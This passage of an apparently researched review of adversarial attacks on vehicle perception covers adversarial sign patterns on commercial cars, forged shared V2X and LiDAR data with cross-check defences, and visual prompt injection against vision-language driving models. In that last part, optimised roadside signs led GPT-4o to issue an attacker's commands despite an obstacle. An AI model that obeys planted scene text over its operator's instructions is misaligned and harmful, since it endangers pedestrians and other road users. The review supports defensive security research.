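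A driver took each car past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons with no other traffic. Each approach began about 50 metres away, beyond the distance at which the car could detect an unaltered sign. Wang and colleagues counted an attack on a stop sign as successful if the car did not display the sign at any time before passing it. For speed limits, they checked the display at the moment of passing, because all three cars that recognised speed limits waited until then to display a new one. The group repeated each combination three times, and every car displayed every unaltered sign.

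| Attack | Average transfer rate in the original paper (%) | Successful combinations on the four cars | Where it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9 | 1 of 10 | C2, stop sign, pattern computed on Faster R-CNN |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 10 | C2, stop sign, pattern computed on YOLOv5 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 | Nowhere |

Both successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Laboratory transfer rates did not predict which attacks would succeed on these cars. FTE, which had transferred best in the laboratory, never worked on them, although its inventors had reported success against an unidentified commercial car. RP₂ did work, despite having transferred worst.

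The two averages measure different things. The original papers generally counted frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches, and it is much harder for a hiding attack to succeed over a whole approach. Some drop was therefore to be expected even if the commercial models were no more robust than the research ones.

Three runs per combination also leave considerable doubt about each result. An attack that works on 60 per cent of approaches would fail all three runs about one time in 16. With 28 combinations, one or two such attacks could easily look like complete failures. Wang and colleagues consider this unlikely because they saw no variation between runs. They say they stopped at three because the tests already took more than two hours per car, and changing sunlight would have affected the results over a longer session.

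They estimate that the findings apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous, because they counted the sales of all five possible brands, although they tested only four, and treated one model as representative of everything a brand sells. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19 per cent. The sample is still much broader than in any earlier test.

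### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that one reason so many attacks had failed was how the cars store detections. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as though the sign were there, even after a minute, but C1 never did.

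Wang and colleagues call this behaviour spatial memorisation. The car stores the type and position of a detected sign and discards them only once it has passed that position. Object tracking, described at the start of the report, bridges gaps in detection of at most about three seconds, but spatial memorisation has no time limit. A car that detects a stop sign once therefore keeps displaying it, even if it doesn't detect the sign again during the approach.

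The effect on an attack follows from simple probability. Divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. Suppose that an attack succeeds in any one segment with probability x and that the segments are independent of each other. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because one detection puts the sign into memory:

hiding rate = x × x × … × x = x^m

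An appearing attack needs only one success. It fails in a given segment with probability 1 − x, and fails throughout the approach with probability (1 − x)^m, so:

appearing rate = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3.1 per cent of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9 per cent. Counting only frames could give both attacks the same score of 50 per cent.

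| Success per segment (%) | Hiding, 2 segments (%) | Hiding, 5 segments (%) | Appearing, 2 segments (%) | Appearing, 5 segments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.03 | 36 | 67.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 3.1 | 75 | 96.9 |
| 80 | 64 | 32.8 | 96 | over 99.9 |
| 95 | 90.3 | 77.4 | 99.8 | over 99.9 |

At equal success rates per segment, an appearing attack succeeds at least as often as a hiding attack, because it has to work in only one segment, while a hiding attack has to work in all of them. If the rates differ between segments, the hiding attack's overall success rate is their product, so one segment with a low rate can ruin the attack. An attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other averages 50 per cent, but on a car with this kind of memory it would always succeed as an appearing attack and never as a hiding attack.

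Wang and colleagues printed stop-sign patterns for all three attacks and tested them outdoors against the research models they were designed to attack. They then applied the formula, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and different assumptions about how quickly a car memorises a sign. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign at each distance. The last row shows the estimated percentage of approaches on which the attack would succeed.

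| Distance to the sign | RP₂ (%) | SIB (%) | FTE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Average of all distances | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Estimate per approach | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

FTE hid the sign well at very short and long distances but almost never between 15 and 20 metres, so a car with memory would usually store the sign at that range. All three attacks used full knowledge of the target model. On six other research models, the average fell from 39.1 per cent of frames to an estimated 12.6 per cent of approaches.

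For appearing attacks, the estimates go the other way. When the attacker knew the model, the version of SIB that makes a false stop sign appear had only about a third of the hiding version's per-frame success rate, but its estimated success rate per approach was 87.6 per cent, about twice that of the hiding version. On other models, the estimates per approach were 64.2 per cent for the appearing version and 12.4 per cent for the hiding one. The group also examined a more elaborate pattern that one paper had presented as an important improvement because it worked over a wider range of distances. It raised the average per-frame rate by about 22 percentage points, but the estimate per approach rose only from 98.2 per cent with the simpler pattern to 100 per cent.

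These are calculations, however, and Wang and colleagues did not try an appearing attack on any of the four cars. A false sign would also have to pass any other checks the manufacturer applies. Brief phantoms did mislead the Tesla and the Mobileye device, which is consistent with the idea that a short success can be enough. But those tests did not examine whether either system had spatial memory.

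### How much the estimates depend on their assumptions

The formula treats the segments as independent, which they rarely are. The light on the sign is the same throughout an approach, and a model that misses the sign at 25 metres is more likely to miss it at 20. If success in one segment guaranteed success in the others, the hiding rate would be x for any number of segments. With five segments and x = 0.5, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.1 to 50 per cent. On the four cars, each combination either always worked or always failed, which suggests that results in different segments are strongly correlated.

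The hiding rate also depends heavily on how long a car needs to memorise a sign. Wang and colleagues know only that this takes at most one second, because they tested nothing shorter, and they average over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For SIB at 30 mph, the measured rates give a hiding rate of about 70 per cent if the car needs a full second and about 0.1 per cent if it needs 0.05 seconds. The published 45.1 per cent averages over this range, so it doesn't predict the result for any particular car.

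Speed changes the number of segments too. The formula for it is:

m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. For a sign detectable from 40 metres and a storage time of one second, an approach at 5 mph has about 18 segments and one at 30 mph has three. An attack that succeeds in 80 per cent of segments would hide the sign on 2 per cent of the slow approaches and 51 per cent of the fast ones. The commercial tests took place at 5 mph for safety. By the group's formula, that speed made the attacks much less likely to succeed, and some of the 28 that failed might have worked at normal speeds.

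The definition of success also favours the cars. An attack counts as a failure even if the stop sign first appears on the display eight metres before the junction. That is too late for a car at 30 mph, which needs about 13 metres to stop even under hard braking. This matters for attacks like RP₂, which hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but lost its effect closer in.

### Whether memory explains the failures

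The results from the four cars give little support to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that spatial memorisation is one potential major factor in the low success rate. If it were the main protection, C1, which had no spatial memorisation, should have been the easiest target, but it resisted all six stop-sign patterns. The car that failed was C2, which remembered signs for at least a minute.

On C2, the two successful patterns must have kept the car from detecting the stop sign throughout an approach of about 20 seconds, three times in a row, so it had no detection to remember. The car recognised every altered speed limit sign, which points to a weakness specific to stop signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have set a strict detection threshold to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model because new designs take years to reach production cars. They cannot check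 either explanation without access to the system. They reported their findings to C2's manufacturer.

Memory remains a plausible explanation for C3 and C4, but it is also plausible that the attack, which was computed on YOLOv5, did not transfer to their models and had no effect in any frame. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would need the model's output for each frame, which normally only the manufacturer can see. A map is an unlikely explanation because the signs stood temporarily on a roof, where no map would have included them.

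The study shows only that hiding attacks from the literature seldom worked on these four cars at low speed, and that when one did work, it worked every time. The low average success rate understates the risk to C2 owners, because an attacker who knew which car was vulnerable could target that model.

The study also leaves out attacks like McAfee's, which change what a sign appears to say. For these attacks, the effect of memory depends on which reading the car keeps. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work at the greatest distance, where the camera captures the least detail. If later readings replace earlier ones, an attack on a speed limit sign only has to work over the last few metres before the sign. Wang and colleagues did not determine which rule the cars follow.

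### What the road record can reveal

In all these tests, the researchers announced what they had done, but after a real attack somebody would have to work out that a car's odd behaviour was caused deliberately.

In 2019 Tesla wrote that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent's report. In early 2020 the researchers who had tested phantoms said that such attacks had not yet occurred in the wild, according to Threatpost. Both statements are now years old, and neither came with an explanation of how anyone would have recognised an attack. Mirsky, one of the phantom researchers, warned that drivers might not notice the image, so that "somebody's car will just react, and they won't understand why."

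Ordinary failures can look the same as attacks. In 2016 a Tesla mistook the white side of a truck for the bright sky and its driver died, according to a Wired article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. No attacker was involved, but if one had hidden the truck, the car's data might have shown the same missing object and lack of braking.

People who interfere openly are much easier to identify. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was deliberate interference, but hardly an adversarial input in the sense used here, since the cone is real and a car with an object on its bonnet has good reason not to move. The protests show that some people want to stop these cars and can do so without knowing any machine learning, so they have no need for a computed pattern. Such a pattern makes more sense for someone who wants to cause a crash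 or avoid being caught, and that person would also try to leave less evidence.

To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the sensor data from the seconds before the error and either the altered object or a clear image of it. The investigator would then have to show that the same software behaves normally without the alteration. An incident report that lists the time, place, speed and damage does not provide this evidence. A written account might mention tape on a sign if somebody noticed it, which could prompt an investigation but would not establish the cause. A reporting system that covers only collisions will omit a car that brakes for an object that isn't there and then drives on.

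Industry counts of cyber incidents do not measure how often people attack vehicles' perception. TechTime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* (2026) summarises a report by Upstream Security, which sells cybersecurity to the car industry. Upstream counted 494 publicly reported incidents in the automotive and mobility sector in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. About 92 per cent were remote, 68 per cent involved data breaches and 44 per cent involved ransomware. The main targets were company servers and the software interfaces that connect cars to them. The AI risks that TechTime describes also concern cloud services, apps and customer support, and it mentions no case of someone misleading a vehicle's cameras or LiDAR. Roughly 40 of the incidents Upstream counted were not remote, and these might merit a closer look.

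How much an absence of confirmed cases would prove depends on how likely people are to recognise an attack. If 20 attacks took place and investigators had a 1 per cent chance of identifying each one, the probability of no confirmed cases would be 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. If the chance of identifying each attack were 10 per cent, that probability would fall to 12 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chance of identification, and it must differ greatly between methods. An image shown on a billboard for half a second disappears before anyone can photograph it. A pattern left on a busy road would make many cars fail at the same spot, which a company could notice by comparing data across its fleet. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence against lasting attacks in places with many automated cars than against brief attacks on single vehicles.

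## Simulated attacks on vehicles that share what they perceive

A car that uses information from nearby cars can react to things its own sensors can't see, but it depends on that information being accurate and not deliberately falsified. Few cars share what they perceive yet, so researchers have studied attacks on this sharing almost entirely with simulators and recorded data.

### Why vehicles share, and what they send

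Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so a delay of a tenth of a second would use up the margin. If an oncoming car had reported the pedestrian two seconds earlier, the first car would have had about 28 metres more in which to stop. *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, from the industry association 5GAA, describes a road demonstration in which two vehicles shared sensor data and triggered a warning of a pedestrian at an obstructed junction.

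Vehicles can share raw sensor data, features that a model extracts from the data, or finished detections. These options correspond to the early, mid-level and late fusion described at the start of the report, except that the data come from several vehicles. A dishonest participant can forge whichever kind of data the vehicles share.

| What vehicles share | Main trade-off | What a dishonest participant has to forge |
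|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Most detail, but needs the most radio capacity | A point cloud that a real LiDAR could have recorded |
| Model features | A compromise between detail and capacity | Numbers that still mislead the model after it merges them with honest vehicles' features |
| Finished detections | Least data, but loses detail | A box with a position, a size and a label |

The survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) describes the sharing of features as the dominant approach.

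### A valid signature on a false report

Before a car sends a V2X message, its software computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks the signature against a certificate from a trusted authority. The check fails if anyone has altered the message on the way or signed it without an approved key.

Suppose a vehicle with valid credentials reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing because its owner changed the data before the software signed them. The receiver can verify that an approved vehicle sent the message and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but these checks don't reveal that the data are false. If a building hides the crossing from the receiver, its own sensors can't detect the error either.

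An authority can revoke the credentials of a car that sends false data, but someone has to detect the false data first. An attacker may also invent several vehicles that appear to confirm each other's reports, known as a Sybil attack. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator that includes these "ghost" vehicles, along with false positions and speeds.

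### False and missing cars in shared LiDAR data

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measured what one dishonest participant could do. The attacker controls a vehicle's hardware and software, holds valid credentials and can send any data, but can't break the cryptography or take over the other cars. The attacker can also inspect the perception model, because the vehicle needs a copy of it to take part.

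The false data must arrive before the victim merges everyone's contributions, and the attacker doesn't yet know what the others will send. The group therefore computed each attack from the previous frame and moved the result to where the target would be in the next one.

The tests used simulated LiDAR data, with 300 scenarios for attacks that add a false car and 300 for attacks that remove a real one. Each scenario had ten consecutive frames and three to five connected vehicles, and the target was within 30 metres of the victim. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

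| What vehicles share | False car added (%) | Real car removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| Model features | 90.0 | 99.3 |
| Finished detections | 98.7 | 0.3 |

Finished detections are the easiest to forge, but sharing them gave by far the best protection against removal. An attacker can leave a car out of its own list but can't delete it from an honest vehicle's list, and the receiver accepts a detection from any sender. A car that accepts a detection from any one of its sensors has the same trade-off, as described earlier.

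With raw data, the attacker can't delete honest vehicles' LiDAR points either, so the attack adds points that disguise the car's shape and keep the detector from recognising it. Only replacing the car's points with points on the ground succeeded in about 5 per cent of cases.

The definition of success was generous for false cars, since any overlap between a detected box and the intended place counted. Even when the group randomly dropped 10 per cent of all messages, success rates stayed above 60 per cent, although they fell by 10 to 20 per cent.

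For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues drove three cars with LiDAR and V2X radios around Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan. They recorded eight scenarios and emulated the attacks using the recordings. In one scenario, the victim was turning right while the attacker's car stood on another road. With raw data sharing, a false car appeared in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped to give way to it. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place, and the attack hid an approaching car for 45 frames. The car reappeared in the last five frames, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision in the emulation.

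These tests used real sensor noise and real radio delays, so they are stronger evidence than simulation alone. But no car received false data while it was driving, and three cooperating cars on a test site are much easier to coordinate than strangers' cars in traffic.

### Cross-checking between vehicles

The group also built a defence. Each vehicle uses its own LiDAR to map the road around it as free, occupied or unknown, and sends this map to the others. The receiver merges the maps and compares them with its list of detected objects. If the list contains a car where another vehicle marked the road as free, the car may be fake. If an occupied area has no detected object, an attacker may have removed one.

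Zhang and colleagues summarise their defence as detecting 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent, but in their detailed results it detected 81 to 84 per cent, depending on the type of attack. When they counted all perception errors, including ordinary ones that no attacker caused, it caught 80 to 85 per cent of false cars but only 38 to 43 per cent of missing ones, with false-alarm rates of 2.0 to 5.6 per cent. They attribute most of the misses to ordinary errors beyond the range of the maps.

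Pedestrians are harder to check because they take up little space, so a small error in a map can look like a conflict. The defence detected about 78 per cent of false pedestrians and 38 per cent of removed ones. Its false alarm rate was around 14 per cent, which would make a car difficult to use in a city if it braked for every false alarm. The labels for detections and false alarms appear to be swapped in the paper.

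In the Mcity recordings, the defence raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 metres in that time and needs 14 metres to brake for a stationary obstacle, so the warning would be useful if the car reacted within half a second.

The defence only works if at least one honest vehicle can see the disputed place. Even when it detects a conflict, it can't always identify which vehicle caused it. If two vehicles disagree about a crossing that the receiver can't see, the receiver needs reports from other vehicles that can, and a majority vote is reliable only if most of them are honest.

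Sharing can also protect a car whose own sensors are under attack. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which scans from neighbouring vehicles exposed false points in one car's LiDAR data.

### Shifts too small for the cross-check

The cross-check has to ignore small conflicts, since honest vehicles never agree perfectly about positions and times. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), by two members of the Mcity group and a new colleague, exploits this tolerance. Its attack moves real cars by up to half a metre in the victim's perception, instead of adding or removing them.

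If an attacker shifts a four-metre-long car sideways by half a metre, the disputed area is only two square metres, compared with about ten for a false car on an empty road. Defences that compare model features also miss the shift, because it changes less than 0.04 per cent of the locations in the shared data and hardly affects an average over all of them.

A half-metre error may be harmless in a single frame, but if it grows steadily in one direction, the tracker estimates sideways movement and the prediction model predicts a lane change. The adversarial trajectories described earlier have the same effect, but they require the attacker to drive close to the victim, whereas this attack only requires sending data.

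In closed-loop simulation, shifting a car's perceived position towards the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 75 per cent of scenarios. Shifting an approaching car's perceived position away increased the risk of a collision in 40 per cent. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of these attacks. A new defence, which examines the data around the objects most important for planning, detected 58 to 84 per cent with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The 2023 detection rates therefore apply to the attacks of that time, and an attacker who knows the defence can evade it much more often. The experiments cover only modular driving systems, so they don't show how an end-to-end model would respond to the same shifts.

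### When one car's mistake burdens the network

An uncompromised car can also send a false report if something has misled its perception. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) examined this with a picture on the road surface that looks like a solid vehicle from one viewpoint, as some street art does. They designed the picture using one detector and tested it on four others in the CARLA driving simulator. Under the best conditions, it misled the detectors in more than 90 per cent of frames, but only once the car was within about 6 to 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers eight metres in less than 0.6 seconds, or about six frames at ten frames a second, so a tracker might not accept the object in time.

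Shuvo and Hossain then simulated the effect on the network. They assumed a car that misreads the picture brakes and sends emergency messages ten times a second instead of once a second. Vehicles within 300 metres receive these messages and may brake or change route. The extra messages take up limited radio capacity, which delays other updates.

They measured this delay as peak age of information. The age of information is the time since the sender generated the newest message that the receiver has. It grows until the next message arrives, and the peak is its value just before then:

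peak age = time between messages + transmission delay of the new message

If a car sends a message every 100 milliseconds and each takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the peak age is 120 milliseconds. If congestion raises the delay to 70 milliseconds, the peak age rises to 170 milliseconds.

In the simulation, the peak age rose by about 68 per cent with 60 vehicles, from 170 to 287 milliseconds, and by 89 per cent with 120 vehicles, to 321 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in the additional 151 milliseconds. That could matter in a tight manoeuvre, but Shuvo and Hossain did not test whether the delay caused a crash or a missed warning. Their conclusion that one picture can reduce a whole network's awareness to unsafe levels goes further than their measurements.

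The baseline of 170 milliseconds is also hard to reconcile with the definition. If each car normally sends one message a second, the peak age of information about any one car is at least 1,000 milliseconds. The simulation may have pooled messages from many vehicles, in which case the result describes the load on the network better than it describes how outdated a driver's information about a particular car would be.

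Every part of the experiment was simulated. CARLA supplied the camera images, while the traffic simulator SUMO and the network simulator OMNeT++ modelled the vehicles' movements and messages. SUMO and OMNeT++ don't simulate cameras, so the network test assumed the misreading. Nobody placed the picture on a real road or measured how production cars decide to send an emergency message.

### Language models as messengers and guards

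Some researchers propose that vehicles exchange sentences instead of features. A sentence takes little bandwidth to send and can express an intention, such as slowing down for a cyclist. It can also contain a false description or an instruction aimed at the model that processes it.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in CARLA with four connected vehicles in 32 scenarios. A vision-language model controlled each vehicle and wrote messages to the others. The study scored the driving out of 100, using a measure similar to the one in the earlier TransFuser tests.

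| Condition | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.9 | – |
| No sharing | 34.7 | – |
| Blocked messages | 39.6 | – |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.3 | 46.3 |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| False content plus invented vehicles | 35.1 | 52.6 |

Accurate messages helped the cars considerably, but cars that received false messages scored lower than cars that received none, mainly because they completed less of the route (43 per cent compared with 56 per cent). The cars that received false messages had fewer collisions than those without messages, even after allowing for the shorter distance.

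The defence used language models to look for harmful content, compare each message with the car's own camera images, and check it against earlier messages and those from other vehicles. The car then ignored senders with poor trust scores. This recovered most of the loss from false content, but the defence was far from perfect at identifying attackers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attackers found, was 62 per cent for false content and only 33 per cent for delayed or repeated messages, which were true when first sent.

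The simulator paused until each model responded, which real traffic can't do. The main defence model took 0.98 seconds per check, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 14 metres in that time. Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the six models they compared, all from 2025, met it. Newer models may detect more false data, but they would also have to respond faster.

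Language models in V2X systems currently summarise messages and assist operators, outside safety-critical control, according to *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026). Even a properly signed roadside notice could contain text that makes such a model break its rules. The paper's defence filters incoming text, restricts the model to a fixed output format and checks the result before any other software acts on it. It allowed no unsafe output in 500 simulated trials with attacks spread over several messages, and took at most 118 milliseconds. Zero failures in 500 trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, even if the trials were independent and typical of real attacks.

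### How far the simulations apply to roads

The basic weakness doesn't depend on any simulator, but the success rates depend on the research models used, how many vehicles take part and what the receiving car does with a report. *LAST-V2X* (2026), which uses language models to generate tests of V2X failures, sensibly requires a test to show that a communication fault changes a vehicle's decision and that the decision has physical consequences. The position-shifting attacks meet that standard in simulation, but PHANTOM's network test doesn't, because it measures only the delay.

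Few vehicles have the technology needed to test these results. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) calls China's programme the most ambitious led by a government, with 20 fully covered cities and more than 11,000 roadside units. Yet only about 4 per cent of vehicles there had C-V2X in 2025, across fewer than 30 models. TechInsights forecasts about 25 per cent by 2030, depending on government mandates.

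ITS International's *C-V2X* (2025) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission adopted final rules for cellular V2X in November 2024. An older forecast in Microwave Journal's *The challenges and opportunities with implementing V2X* was that only 16 per cent of vehicles produced in North America in 2030 would have the technology. In its roadmap, 5GAA expects mass deployment of the newer 5G version to begin between 2026 and 2029.

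These figures count vehicles with radios, but a radio that sends only position and speed doesn't share what the vehicle perceives. So attacks on shared LiDAR data or features are mostly a problem for future systems, while false position messages could already affect equipped cars that act on them.

Low adoption limits the number of targets, but it also weakens cross-checking. Suppose an attacker and a victim both share perception and nine other cars are nearby. If 4 per cent of cars take part and they are spread randomly through traffic, the chance that at least one of the nine can act as a witness is 31 per cent. At 25 per cent participation, the chance rises to 92 per cent, although the witness must also be honest and have a clear view of the disputed place. The simulated defence had three to five connected vehicles in every scenario, so its detection rates are probably too optimistic for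 the first years of deployment.

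## Experiments on driving systems built on vision-language models

Hostile text can reach a language model in a car by radio or through the camera, which records every sign, poster and shop window in view. Developers want vision-language models to use text in camera images, because a handwritten detour notice can matter as much as a permanent sign. In experiments, some of these models also followed text from people with no authority over the road.

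### From an image and a prompt to a manoeuvre

A vision-language model combines three components. An image encoder turns each camera image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A tokenizer splits the prompt, the written instruction from the developer or operator, into short pieces of text called tokens, and these become vectors too. A language model then processes all the vectors together and generates an answer token by token:

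y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

Here I is the image, p the prompt and y the answer. The encoder is f_v, the tokenizer f_t and the language model f_l.

To drive a car, the system has to turn this answer into movement. DriveLM, a research system, gives the model six camera images and a series of questions about what is around the car and what will happen next. The last answer is a command, such as to brake or turn left, which a controller can carry out.

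Vision-language-action models produce the trajectory themselves. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo does this. Its language model receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt as one sequence of tokens, and continues the sequence with a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network, the action expert, refines random numbers into a trajectory. It uses the language model's internal calculations for the whole sequence, so the images can influence the trajectory both directly and through the explanation.

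A conventional sign recogniser has a fixed list of possible outputs. If someone holds up a board telling drivers to carry on, the recogniser has no category for it, so the car ignores it. A vision-language model can work out what the board means. However, it processes the operator's prompt and the words on the board as vectors in the same calculation, and no part of the software ensures that it follows only the prompt's instructions. Developers can train the model to give the prompt priority, but an attacker may be able to overcome this learned tendency through visual prompt injection.

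A driving system that ignored all text in the scene would not be vulnerable to malicious signs, but it would lose much of the benefit of reading text. For example, a car should usually follow a road worker's handwritten sign, even though that is also an unexpected instruction from a stranger. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls the problem of telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones "trust boundary confusion".

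### A search for signs that give orders

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", reports the most detailed experiment on visual prompt injection against vehicles. The attacker can put up a sign but can't touch the vehicle or break into its computers. The attack is black-box and based on queries to the target model, but the attacker knows the vehicle's task and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

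Holding up a sign with an obvious command often failed. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o correctly told the car to stop despite two different signs urging it to go. When the group changed only the colours of one sign, the model told the car to go. They therefore searched for wording and appearance together:

maximise Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ] over π

Here π is the phrase and colours of the sign, and g places that sign in image Iᵢ. The target model f receives the altered image and the prompt p. The term in brackets equals one if the model gives the answer yᵢ that the attacker wants, and zero otherwise. A single design has to work in many views, as with the printed patterns described earlier, but here the attacker counts successful answers because the model's gradients are unavailable.

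The search first uses another language model to generate short phrases. The model is given feedback on which phrases changed the target's answer and generates more, until there is a small dictionary. An optimiser then tests combinations of phrase and colour, focusing on the kinds that succeed most often.

For the driving tests, the group chose street scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision, taken from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They added the signs digitally and gave DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5. They then printed signs for a small robotic car with another robot blocking its path. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

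| Test | Model | Without a sign (%) | With a sign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images used in the search | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 81.8 |
| New driving images | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| New driving images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 87.8 |
| Robotic car, sign beside the path | GPT-4o | 4.3 | 92.5 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
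| Robotic car, sign beside the path | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The signs worked as well on new images as on those used in the search, at least with GPT-4o, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will record. GPT-4o was also easier to attack, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition. If they are right, an improvement in the model's ordinary abilities made it more vulnerable to this attack.

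The wording of the signs mattered more than their colours. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to move forward, GPT-4o complied in 84 per cent of cases with the full method, 66 per cent with plain black and white signs, and 58 per cent with optimised colours but a phrase picked at random from a list. A language model had compiled that list for this purpose, so the last figure doesn't show what an arbitrary sign would achieve.

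In the robotic car test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. The model's description of the scene was largely correct but its decision was wrong, so checking whether it had detected the obstacle would not have exposed the attack. A hiding attack, by contrast, would have removed the obstacle from the description.

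In individual examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the model's decision. A passer-by who can't read the language is less likely to report such a sign. In another example, the model obeyed a genuine stop sign until the group added their own sign elsewhere in the scene.

### What these rates mean for a moving car

The attack's effect on InternVL2.5 was much weaker than the 51 per cent suggests. On the new driving images, the model already gave the attacker's answer in 33 per cent of cases without any sign. Assuming the sign never corrected any of those answers, it changed about 27 per cent of the rest, compared with about 82 per cent for GPT-4o. The study gives margins of around 15 percentage points on both the 51 and 33 per cent figures, so part of the difference between them could be chance. The 33 per cent suggests that the model's commands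 were too erratic for driving even without an attacker, but it doesn't show how often the model would have driven towards a pedestrian, because the attacker's answers included commands to turn or stop as well as to move forward.

In each trial of the driving tests, a model responded to one recorded scene, and its decision did not affect the next image. The tests with the robotic car included real printing, lighting and camera distortion, but the group appears to have scored the model's commands for photographs taken from the car rather than whole drives. The figures of 87.8 and 92.5 per cent are therefore best understood as rates per photograph.

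Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing with a pedestrian four metres ahead, and the model issues a new command every half second. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers the four metres in two seconds, or four consecutive commands. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 84 per cent for commands to move forward. If errors are independent, all four commands would be wrong in 0.84⁴, or about 50 per cent, of cases. If errors are perfectly correlated, the figure would be 84 per cent. Both figures are high because the attack has to keep succeeding for only two seconds, whereas a stop sign has to stay hidden from an approaching car for nearly five.

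The calculation assumes that nothing else in the car would brake. DriveLM used only camera images, and the group did not include emergency braking, LiDAR or a separate planner with its own detections. Any of these might stop the car for a pedestrian, but they would be less likely to prevent a wrong turn into a clear road, because the car might not come close to anything.

The group's only closed-loop test used a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. Without an attack, the drone always landed on the safer roof. With the attacker's sign on the other roof, it landed there in 92 per cent of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing. The test supports the claim that an injected command can keep working throughout a manoeuvre. However, a landing drone has time to view the sign, and choosing between two roofs is simpler than driving in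 traffic.

Another limit is the attacker's knowledge of the system. Anyone can query GPT-4o, but a company's own driving model and its system prompt are usually not public. An attacker could design a sign using an open model from the same family and hope that it also works on the company's model. The tests on new images don't measure this kind of transfer, because they changed the scenes but kept the same model and prompt.

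### Newer models and models trained to drive

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are models from 2024 that were not built for driving. Burbano and colleagues argue that training on driving tasks would not by itself remove the weakness, but they did not test this.

*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) tested text in images on four newer general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL. Small computed changes to images in which the text had become hard to read made it readable to the models again, and also made the models refuse harmful instructions less often. The tests did not involve vehicles, but the results show that text in images remained a problem after 2024.

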